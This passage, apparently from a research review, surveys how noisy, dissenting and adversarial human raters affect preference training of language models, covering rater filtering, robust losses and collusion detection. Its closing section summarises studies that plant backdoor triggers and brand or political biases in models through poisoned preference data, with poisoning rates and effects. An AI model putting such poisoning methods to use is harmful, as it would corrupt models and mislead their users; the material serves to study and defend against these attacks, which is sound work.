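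The method also beat DPO when paid workers under time pressure wrote 1,000 example answers and made the comparisons. Before making comparisons, workers had to answer three easy screening questions correctly. The researchers also mixed three easy questions into the writing task to filter out poor responses. The study therefore combined rater filtering with a more tolerant training method, but it did not measure what the screening contributed.

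### Cleaning real datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets, without adding any noise of their own. The methods find suspect data in different ways:

- GPT-4o scores both answers, and a label is suspect if the recorded loser scores higher.
- Eight models trained on the dataset score every pair, and the labels with the smallest gaps in favor of the recorded winner are suspect.
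- Six public reward models form a committee, and a label is suspect if more than half of them, or in another version all of them, score the loser higher.
- Simple rules judge the text instead of the label, for example by keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts.

Most of these methods have two versions, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, and used a separate reward model to score its answers. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. All rows except the last two use DPO.

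| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
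| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| None, robust DPO | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| Committee majority, remove, robust DPO | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

Removing the pairs that a committee majority rejected gave the best DPO score on every dataset. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, however, cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of 52 cases. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people, only three methods raised it.

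Removing suspect pairs led to higher scores than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 matched comparisons. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so a model learns nothing useful from either label order. Some rejected pairs had correct labels, so flipping them introduced errors.

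They attribute the committee's success to its diversity. They argue that when both answers are harmful, a single judge keeps about half of such pairs, while the committee's mixed votes remove more of them. But if six models voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs. A more likely explanation is that six strong reward models make fewer mistakes together than one judge does alone.

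Some results in the table are hard to explain. The pairs that the whole committee rejects are a subset of those that a majority rejects. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the unanimously rejected pairs cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing all the majority-rejected pairs raised it to 8.48. With the smallest-gaps method on HelpSteer2, removing 10% of pairs gave 5.66 and removing 20% gave 6.53. The tables give one number per combination, without error bars, and jumps like these suggest that differences of a few tenths could be due to chance. For the methods that need a removal rate, Yeh and Li also reported the best of four rates, which favors those methods.

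The committee's advantage did hold in repeated tests. Removing the data it rejected raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and the four datasets, and in 11 of 16 cases with four other language models. The largest drop, from 6.92 to 4.31, came with CPO, a relative of DPO, on HelpSteer2. However, GPT-4o rated that model's answers at least as good as those of the model trained on uncleaned data 70.5% of the time, so the two evaluations conflicted on whether cleaning had helped.

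That percentage counts ties as successes, which makes it look more impressive than it is. Two identical models would score above 50% whenever the judge declared any ties. On UltraFeedback, every cleaning method reached at least 58% by this measure, including the ten that lowered the average score.

### Cleaning helped the robust loss too

Cleaning the data improved robust DPO on all four datasets, even though its loss is designed for noisy labels. On Anthropic-HH, its score rose by 1.15, from 4.24 to 5.39, compared with a rise of 1.29 for plain DPO. Many of the pairs that the committee rejects have bad prompts or two bad answers, which a correction for flipped labels does not address.

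In the same rows, robust DPO scored lower even with cleaned data than plain DPO did with uncleaned data, on every dataset. This is the benchmark's closest comparison between filtering and tolerance, and it strongly favors filtering. But the published settings don't include a noise rate for robust DPO, which depends heavily on it, and they list the same learning rate and drift penalty for the whole benchmark. The result is therefore better evidence of how robust DPO performs without tuning than of what it can achieve.

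The comparison also gives filtering more information than robust DPO. Four of the committee's six reward models have 27 billion parameters or more, and one has 70 billion. Filtering with them transfers some of their judgment to an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas robust DPO uses only the original labels. The final scores come from another reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the committee. Yeh and Li got broadly similar results with two other scorers, but these were also reward models, and one has the same developer as a committee member. Their human check covered 50 prompts and tested whether people agreed with GPT-4o.

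Yeh and Li had no true labels, so they could not count how many errors the filters caught or how many good labels the filters discarded. They warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. None of the 13 methods uses information about who gave a label, so the benchmark offers no evidence about excluding raters.

### Estimating reliability while the model trains

A rater model can also be part of training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give every rater an estimated reliability η, the chance that their label is right. When a label arrives, the method combines η with p, the model's current probability that the recorded winner really is better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the label is right is

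w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

Suppose the model scores the recorded winner 3 points below the loser, so p is 0.05. If the label comes from a rater with a reliability of 90%, w is 0.31. From a rater at 60%, it is 0.07. The model then trains on

w × L + (1 − w) × L′

where L is again the loss on the label as given and L′ the loss on the reversed label. In plain DPO, this label would push the model toward the recorded winner with a strength of 0.95. Here the push is 0.26 for the more reliable rater and 0.02 for the other. After each batch, the method moves every rater's η toward the average w of their recent labels, and the cycle repeats.

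At any fixed η, this trains the model exactly as Xu and colleagues' loss does, except that each rater, rather than each pair, has a flip probability. Like Khetan and colleagues' method, it compares raters with the model, so it can work with one label per pair. It also shares that method's weakness. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the raters' true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match true preferences, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. In a test with one or two simulated raters and added noise, the estimates stayed close to the true values.

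The main experiments used datasets without rater identities, so they treated all labels as coming from one rater, and the method estimated a single noise rate during training. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. The table shows win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
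|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO, which cancels the influence of extreme outliers | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| RE-PO applied to DPO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Robust DPO again failed to beat plain DPO, this time on data with no added noise. RE-PO beat every alternative in the table, but its lead depends on the settings. On Mistral-7B, Cao and colleagues started η at 0.9 and gained seven points over DPO. Starting it at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of two or three points. They compared these settings on AlpacaEval itself, so the seven-point gain is probably an overestimate. When they applied RE-PO to other losses, it usually helped, though label smoothing did better in two of eight length-adjusted comparisons.

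### Using real rater identities

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, including some domain experts, records who gave each label. About four people judged each pair. When Cao and colleagues modeled each MultiPref rater's reliability separately, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. However, they compared this only with plain DPO, and not with a run on the same data that treated all the labels as one rater's, so it is unclear whether knowing the raters helped.

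Huang and colleagues also used MultiPref to test their confusion-matrix method, which gives pairs weights based on how much reliable raters agree. They tested it with three training losses, two language models, two datasets and three measures of quality. It raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered four slightly. The largest gains came with SimPO, a loss that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. On HelpSteer2, SimPO without their method had made Llama-3-8B worse than it was before preference training.

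The next table separates the parts of the method, using DPO, Llama-3-8B and MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary vote, without votes that raters marked as unsure | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Rater model only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
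| Rater model and weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The rater model accounts for most of the gain, but it also works as a filter. Ordinary voting produced ties on 12% of MultiPref pairs, while the rater model produced ties on 29%. The method drops tied pairs before training, so it trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Training time fell by 19%, which matches the reduction in data almost exactly, though Huang and colleagues present the saving as a benefit of focusing on better signals. Dropping unsure votes removed only 4% of votes, so that comparison does not show whether a filter that removed as many pairs as the rater model would have done as well. A useful test would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating anything about the raters.

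The HelpSteer2 results give another reason to doubt that the gains come from knowing the raters. The dataset has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the record, from first to sixth, as a separate rater. The method still improved most scores. The researchers found systematic differences between positions and take these as a sign that the substitute captures something real. But if the method can improve scores without tracking actual people, much of its benefit may come from discarding or down-weighting contested pairs.

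The MultiPref estimates also show a risk in excluding raters by reliability score. Most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some fell below 0.4. The researchers found that this low group was mainly people who had labeled very few pairs, so their estimates were still imprecise. Excluding everyone below 0.4 would have removed many raters with little evidence that their labels were bad.

### The missing comparison

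None of these studies excludes raters and trains with a robust loss on the same data. Yeh and Li compare filters and losses but ignore raters. Ye and colleagues screen raters but don't measure the effect. The two methods tested on MultiPref keep every rater and down-weight labels or pairs.

MultiPref could support the experiment. Its 227 raters gave an average of 184 votes each, enough to tell most careful raters from random clickers. One model could train on the votes left after excluding the worst raters, and another on all the votes with a tuned robust loss. A fair test would also need a third model, trained with a robust loss on 41,844 pairs with one vote each. MultiPref used that many votes to cover 10,461 pairs four times, but a developer who planned to use a robust loss from the start would have had little reason to pay for repeated votes.

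## Reanalyses of real ratings: disagreement mistaken for error

Most of the methods above treat an unusual label as a probable mistake. Researchers can test that assumption in datasets that record who gave each rating, by checking whether raters contradict themselves and whether those who disagree with the majority hold a stable view.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalyzed two such datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100 with a slider. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones to bring out disagreement, and asked 100 people in the United States to score all of them from 0 to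 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as a conflict if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs conflicted (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 did (36%). They also report that the median PRISM rater conflicted on 56% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%. They conclude that inconsistency is normal among raters and not caused by a few bad ones.

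The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, and probably comes from a larger set of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, of which 55% conflict. The pairs are also matched only by prompt, so they can compare ratings of different answers. A PRISM rater who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same prompt 40 is rating properly. Four answers make six pairs, so the 8,011 opening prompts could yield up to about 48,000 such pairs, enough to account for the whole larger set.

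Of the 136 conflicts, 65 involved identical answers, and in 44 of those the answers also came from the same model. These 44 are real contradictions, such as one person giving the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, four a misunderstanding of the task, and one a sincere but unsettled view. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so a few raters may just have left the slider in the middle. Because the researchers examined only conflicting pairs, the 44 cases do not show how often PRISM raters contradict themselves.

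The PluriHarms figures rest on seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the prompts differ in meaning, so different scores are reasonable. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, and 17% of raters' score pairs for them differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for a pair asking for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which two of the 15 participants (13%) changed their scores by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

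### What filtering them would change

To see how inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured the variance of each rater's scores within each theme. They then divided it by the variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores for one theme are no more alike than their scores for random prompts.

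Raters with below-median ratios scored harm 13 points higher on average than the others. This is the gap between the two halves of the workforce, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering. Removing the inconsistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points, because the average of all raters lies midway between the two halves.

The researchers also simulated a project that collects five ratings per prompt and labels a prompt harmful if most of them exceed 50. They report that filtering flips 18.6% of these majority judgments. According to their appendix, using only the consistent raters flips 17 of the 150 judgments (11%), and using only the inconsistent ones flips 11 judgments. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together. Using a random half of the raters would also flip some judgments, because so many prompts are borderline, but the paper does not report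 that comparison.

The ratio can also make a careful rater look inconsistent. Suppose five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous, and a rater scores them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95. If their scores vary about as much across the whole dataset, the ratio is close to 1, which counts as inconsistent. A second rater who scores all five between 80 and 95 because privacy sounds serious will get a much lower ratio, as long as their other scores vary more. The second rater also has the higher harm scores, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the measure itself.

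Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested did not predict the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen for consistent raters. The raters also did not split into good and bad groups. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between raters account for about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between themes account for about half. Rewriting the questions on the worst themes might therefore help more than removing raters.

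If the lenient scores come from carelessness, keeping them biases the average, because the errors share a direction. Neither more ratings nor a loss designed for random flips will correct that bias. If the lenient scores reflect a sincere view, filtering them out teaches the model a stricter standard than the workforce holds. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

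### How a careful minority disappears

Some raters are consistent but disagree with most of the others. Suppose 100 raters compare pairs of answers, and in 30% of the pairs one answer is frank about a sensitive subject while the other is cautious. Eighty raters always prefer the cautious answer and 20 always prefer the frank one. On the remaining pairs, all 100 have the same preference. Each rater also makes a mistake 10% of the time and picks the answer they like less.

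An agreement-based filter compares raters with each other. If each rater slips 10% of the time, two people with the same preference agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, when both slip or neither does. Two people with opposite preferences agree 18% of the time. Over all the pairs, a majority rater agrees with a random colleague 78% of the time, and a minority rater does so 67% of the time. A majority rater who clicked at random on 40% of the pairs would also score 67%. With a few hundred comparisons per rater, a cutoff of 72% removes nearly all of the minority and almost nobody else.

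A rater model that assumes a single true answer, such as Dawid and Skene's, treats the majority's preference as the truth. It then estimates accuracy at 90% for majority raters and 66% for minority raters (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%). With log-odds weights, a minority vote counts less than a third as much as a majority vote. RE-PO, which estimates reliability during training, would also rate the minority as less reliable.

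A robust loss can remove the minority's influence without identifying its members. On the divided pairs, the frank answer wins 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the votes. This is the same share as in the earlier example, where 20% of labels flipped at random, so robust DPO with a noise rate of 20% returns a 90–10 preference for caution, which is how the majority alone would vote. With a noise rate of 10%, the true rate of slips, it recovers the real 80–20 split. The published noise estimates of 20% to 40% are too high for this purpose because they include disagreement.

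| Treatment of the divided pairs | Frank answer's chance of winning | Fitted gap in favor of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' real preferences, without slips | 20% | 1.4 |
| Plain training on all labels | 26% | 1.0 |
| Agreement filter | 10% | 2.2 |
| Simple majority of five raters | 11% | 2.0 |
| Single-truth rater model, five raters | 4% | 3.1 |
| Robust DPO, noise rate 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO, noise rate 10% | 20% | 1.4 |

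Even with the correct reward gap, the minority does not get the answers it wants, because training on a single reward pushes the language model toward whichever answer scores higher. With a gap of 1.4 and a drift penalty of 0.1, the odds of the cautious answer grow by a factor of about a million in the idealized optimum, so almost every user gets the cautious answer. To serve both groups, the developer has to keep their preferences separate.

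### Giving each group its own answer

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a rater model in which each item has one true label per group instead of one for everybody. Each rater has a competence, the chance that they give their group's label on an item. Otherwise they answer out of habit, for example by clicking the same option every time. A rater who disagrees with the majority but matches their own group keeps a high competence.

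Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, split 80–20 between two groups, with 500 two-choice items and five labels per item. They varied how often the groups disagreed and raised the share of random answers from zero to 25%. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three later rater models recovered the majority's labels but lost more of the minority's as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as random answers increased. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar model that assumes one true label per item.

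Smaller minorities require many more labels per item. If the minority makes up 10% of the workforce and raters get items at random, 59% of items with five labels have none from the minority. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, while a minority of 10% needed more than 15. NUTMEG overestimates disagreement when the groups rarely differ, so it can report noise as a minority opinion.

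The results on real ratings were mixed. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues did not test NUTMEG on preference training, where it usually could not be used because each pair has only one label.

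NUTMEG also requires knowing who belongs to which group. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a proposed group shares a view by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. In the example above, minority raters agree with each other 82% of the time and with the majority 63% of the time, a ratio of 1.3. Twenty raters clicking at random would agree with each other and with outsiders half the time, a ratio of 1. Most of the researchers' own measures adjust for how common each answer is. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculate it each time.

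They applied the test to DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for 350 chatbot conversations. To build it, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had 123 people rate every conversation, then removed 19 of them for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks threaten minority views less than an agreement filter does, because they are based on how people worked and not on whether those people disagreed with others. However, someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would still fail the checks.

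Among racial groups in the 104 remaining raters, Latine raters agreed most by a measure that adjusts for chance, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Grouping raters by a single trait can also hide views shared within smaller groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a finding by Homan and colleagues that safety ratings differed little by race or gender alone but did differ between groups defined by both. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) studies safety ratings with multilevel models, which can estimate such combined effects. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from rater error needs more work.

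Demographic groups may miss most of the stable differences between raters. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Yet individual raters were fairly predictable. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's scores, its predictions for the other 50 prompts were off by 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the average scores of all raters. Some of this improvement may come from learning who tends to give high scores, but it shows that these raters were not just answering at random. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by behavior instead of demographics, but have not tested this with NUTMEG.

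### Telling error from dissent

Some disagreement is error, so keeping every label leaves many bad ones in the data. In the politeness test, even majority voting often did better than training on every raw label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. Zhang and colleagues attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error, so treating every disagreement as error would be wrong most of the time.

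Asking raters the same question twice separates disagreement from error better than comparing raters with each other. In the example above, a careful rater in either the majority or the minority gives the same answer to a repeated pair 82% of the time, while a random clicker does so half the time. If each rater sees 20 repeated pairs and must match their earlier answer on at least 14, about 94% of clickers and about 5% of careful raters in each group fail.

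Repeats can also supply the noise rate for a robust loss. If raters match their own earlier answers a share a of the time, and slips are independent, the slip rate is

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

When a is 0.82, e is 10%, which is the setting that recovered the 80–20 split. This estimate includes only random slips. It misses errors that come from misreading the instructions the same way both times, and it is too low if raters remember their first answers.

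Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares repeat tests with checks against an expert's answers and finds that repeats work better, both in theory and in numerical tests. For preference comparisons, the developer should swap the order of the answers the second time, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the first answer will look perfectly consistent.

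A careful rater who finds two answers almost equally good may choose differently the next day, so a low score on a repeat test does not always mean carelessness. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) reports that one expert who annotated the same text repeatedly divided it in stable places but labeled the segments differently, sometimes where more than one reading was legitimate. The paper argues that if the labels in a supposedly human annotation are as stable as the boundaries, the annotation looks like a model's work. This evidence comes from one person on one kind of task, but it suggests that a near-perfect score on a repeat test could point to a rater who is using a chatbot.

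Wu's study of human raters is less direct evidence of instability. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices, but on four trials each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. This shows that people are weakly committed to such choices, but not that they would choose differently if asked again, which is what a repeat test measures.

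Rewording an item tests whether people respond to its meaning or to particular words. The developer can show each version to different raters without collecting extra ratings, but a difference in scores may then come from the people rather than the wording. Showing both versions to the same person avoids this problem but requires extra ratings. The new wording must not change the question. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues reject replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because that adds a second criterion.

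Another option is to ask raters to explain their labels and later review their own explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) counts a label as an individual error if the rater later decides that their explanation did not make sense. This judges raters by their own standards, so a careful rater can disagree with the others without being counted as wrong, but it requires written explanations.

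None of these tests identifies a rater who consistently applies the wrong criterion, such as rating politeness when the task is to rate accuracy. Agreement within groups can show that several raters interpret the task this way, and their explanations can show whether that interpretation is reasonable. But raters who agree on wrong answers in advance can also repeat those answers and match each other, so these tests can't distinguish them from a sincere minority.

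## Attack studies: coordinated and subtle raters

Screening by agreement treats a rater who often agrees with colleagues as probably honest. It fails against raters who plan their answers together, since they agree with each other whatever the truth is, and against raters who lie about only a few items, since they are honest the rest of the time. Researchers have simulated both kinds of attack, on crowdsourced labels and in preference training.

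### How colluders vouch for each other

Suppose honest raters are right on 75% of two-choice items, so any two agree 62.5% of the time. A random clicker agrees with any other rater half the time. Colluders who all submit the same random answer also agree with honest raters half the time, but they always agree with each other. The table shows each kind of rater's average agreement with everyone else in a large workforce.

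| Share of raters who are bad | Honest rater | Independent clicker | Colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 59% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 56% | 50% | 75% |

Clickers who act independently always have the lowest agreement scores. Once colluders exceed 20% of the workforce, they score higher than honest raters, so a filter that removes the raters with the lowest agreement removes honest raters before colluders.

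Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared the two kinds of bad rater on four public datasets with 10 or 20 real labels per item. They added simulated accounts that labeled every item, until those accounts supplied half of the labels. In one series of tests each account answered at random, and in the other all the accounts gave the same random answer.

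When the accounts clicked independently, majority voting became less accurate, but there was little harm to Dawid-Skene or to GLAD, a rater model that also estimates how difficult each item is. When the accounts colluded, all three methods lost a lot of accuracy on every dataset.

Suppose ten honest raters, each 75% accurate, vote between two answers, and a coin flip settles ties. The majority is right 95% of the time. Adding ten raters who click at random, independently of each other, lowers that to 88%. Adding ten colluders instead lowers it to about 51%, because the honest raters can at best tie the vote when the colluders' shared answer is wrong. Rater models don't help here, since they rate the colluders as accurate because they agree perfectly.

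Ueda and colleagues propose giving less weight to raters who label many items. They divide each label's weight by the estimated probability that its rater would label that item. In their dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the average rater labeled 49 of 800 items, which corresponds to a weight of about 16, while an account that labels everything gets a weight of 1. This weighting made voting and both rater models more accurate against colluders.

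The test favored the method, though, because 10 fake accounts among 174 supplied half the labels on that dataset and so stood out by volume. Colluders who labeled no more items than anyone else would have kept their full weight. With no fake accounts added, the method helped on the two datasets where busier raters were less accurate, mainly when items had few labels. On the other two, it made little difference or did slight harm. A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because measuring raters' accuracy requires the true answers.

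### Detection from the pattern of agreement

Average agreement discards information about who agrees with whom, which the full table of agreement rates keeps.

If two honest raters agree at rate a, then 2a − 1 = c₁c₂, where c = 2p − 1 as before. A table of these products has rank one, so every row is a multiple of every other row. Dividing the product for a rater and a colleague by the colleague's c gives an estimate of the rater's own c, and if everyone is honest, this estimate is about the same whichever colleague is used.

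*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) limits how much colluding raters can change anyone's estimated skill. Its algorithm collects one estimate of a rater's skill, c, from each colleague, drops the F highest and F lowest, and averages the rest. It repeats this for all raters until the values settle. F is the largest number of adversaries that the developer expects among any rater's colleagues.

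For example, in a group of six honest raters with c = 0.5 and two colluders who share random answers, an honest rater's five honest colleagues might give estimates of 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, while the two colluders give zero. The plain average is 0.36, or an accuracy of 68%. With F = 2, the algorithm drops both zeros and the two highest values, and the average of the rest is 0.48, or an accuracy of 74%. For a colluder, the six honest raters give estimates near zero and the other colluder gives a very high one. The algorithm drops the high one, so its estimate for the colluder is near zero, which corresponds to guessing.

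The algorithm can recover the honest raters' skills only if those raters share enough items, and Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly how well connected the network of shared items must be. If the developer assigns work so that overlaps are random, the tolerable share of adversaries is about 1 / (2 log log n) for n raters. This share shrinks slowly as n grows and is still about 16% with ten billion raters. The result is asymptotic, so it is only a rough guide for a workforce of a few hundred.

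One experiment compared the algorithm with 12 other methods on 17 real datasets in which randomly chosen raters had been corrupted. The algorithm did best on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it was the only method that withstood corruption of about half the workforce. In the other dataset, the ordinary raters were themselves unreliable. Other methods were more accurate on some of the original datasets, which had no added adversaries, so a developer who uses this defense may lose accuracy when nobody is attacking.

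The algorithm assumes that each honest rater has one accuracy for all items. Traganitis and Giannakis instead allow each honest rater a full confusion matrix. Their clustering algorithm sorts raters into two groups using the fact that an honest rater's column in the agreement table is then a combination of other honest raters' columns. The method identifies the honest group by using a trusted rater or by assuming that most raters are honest. It then merges the other group's labels into a single answer per item and counts that answer as one more rater instead of discarding it, so 30 colluders get one vote between them.

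In one test, 60 simulated raters each labeled about a fifth of 5,000 items. The adversaries agreed on a wrong answer for half the items and answered the rest correctly. As their number grew, Dawid-Skene's accuracy quickly fell to about 50%. The new method was the most accurate of those tested until adversaries made up half the workforce. The version with one trusted rater also did better than the alternatives at most higher shares. Results on six real datasets with simulated adversaries were broadly similar, but accuracy dipped on some when only 10% of raters were adversaries, possibly because the clustering has trouble finding a small group.

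The method failed more seriously when the adversaries imitated honest raters' ordinary errors and corrupted only a small share of the items. The algorithm put all the raters in one group, so it detected no adversaries.

### Why subtle raters escape both approaches

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern one topic, such as a company's products. Attackers reverse 200 of those 300 labels, and every other label is correct. The noise rate is 2% overall and 67% on that topic.

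A model trained with a robust loss set for 2% noise still learns the attackers' preference on the targeted topic. The right answer wins 33% of the recorded comparisons there, and the corrected loss adjusts that to (0.333 − 0.02) / 0.96, which is still 33%. Setting a separate noise rate of 67% for this topic would recover the right preference, but the developer would have to know that most of the topic's labels were wrong. Trimming the worst-fitting 2% of labels makes the result worse. After the first fit, the topic's 100 honest labels fit worst, so the method drops all of them and leaves only the attackers' labels on the topic.

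Filtering raters works little better. If the attacked topic makes up 3% of the work and gold questions cover all topics in proportion, a 20-question test has a 54% chance of containing no question on that topic. A rater who is 75% accurate elsewhere and reverses every answer on the attacked topic has an expected accuracy of 73.5%. With a pass mark of 13, about 13% of such raters fail, compared with 10% of honest raters. Agreement with colleagues changes just as little, because the other 97% of the rater's work is honest.

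Testing the finished reward model on held-out comparisons from the same workforce can even favor a model corrupted by the attack. If the held-out labels contain the same errors, a model that has learned the attackers' preference matches 99% of them, while a model that has learned the correct preferences matches only 98%.

### Poisoning preference data

Deliberately adding bad examples to training data is called data poisoning. Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or subject, called the trigger. The experiments differ in how much of the data the attacker controls.

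- Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who write prompts and choose between the model's replies.
- Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, gave the attacker more control, including the power to rewrite some of the preferred replies.
- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) likewise considers a developer who adopts poisoned preference pairs.
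- Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated ordinary users, who can only send prompts and vote replies up or down.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | With the trigger, the model scores the safe reply higher in 43% of pairs, down from 73% |
| Rando and Tramèr, final language model | Prompts and labels | 5% | The trigger brings out harmful replies |
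| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, labels and some replies | 3% | With the trigger, mentions of a chosen brand or political subject rise by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Whole preference pairs | 10% | The model learns nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the behavior carries over only partly to new prompts |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 1% | The model picks a false financial claim over a true one 73% of the time, up from 34% |

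Rando and Tramèr found that about 210 poisoned comparisons were enough to corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the language model trained with it took about 2,100. An attack limited to one harmful topic succeeded with 3% poisoning, though it spread little to other topics. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 74% and 75% at every poisoning rate, so a normal accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

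Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker. That depends on the size of the workforce. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had done equal amounts of work, two of them would have supplied 5% of the data. However, Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels, that the same person wrote the prompt and judged the replies, and that both stages of training used the same prompts. Giving the writing and judging to different people would make the attack harder, but they did not test this.

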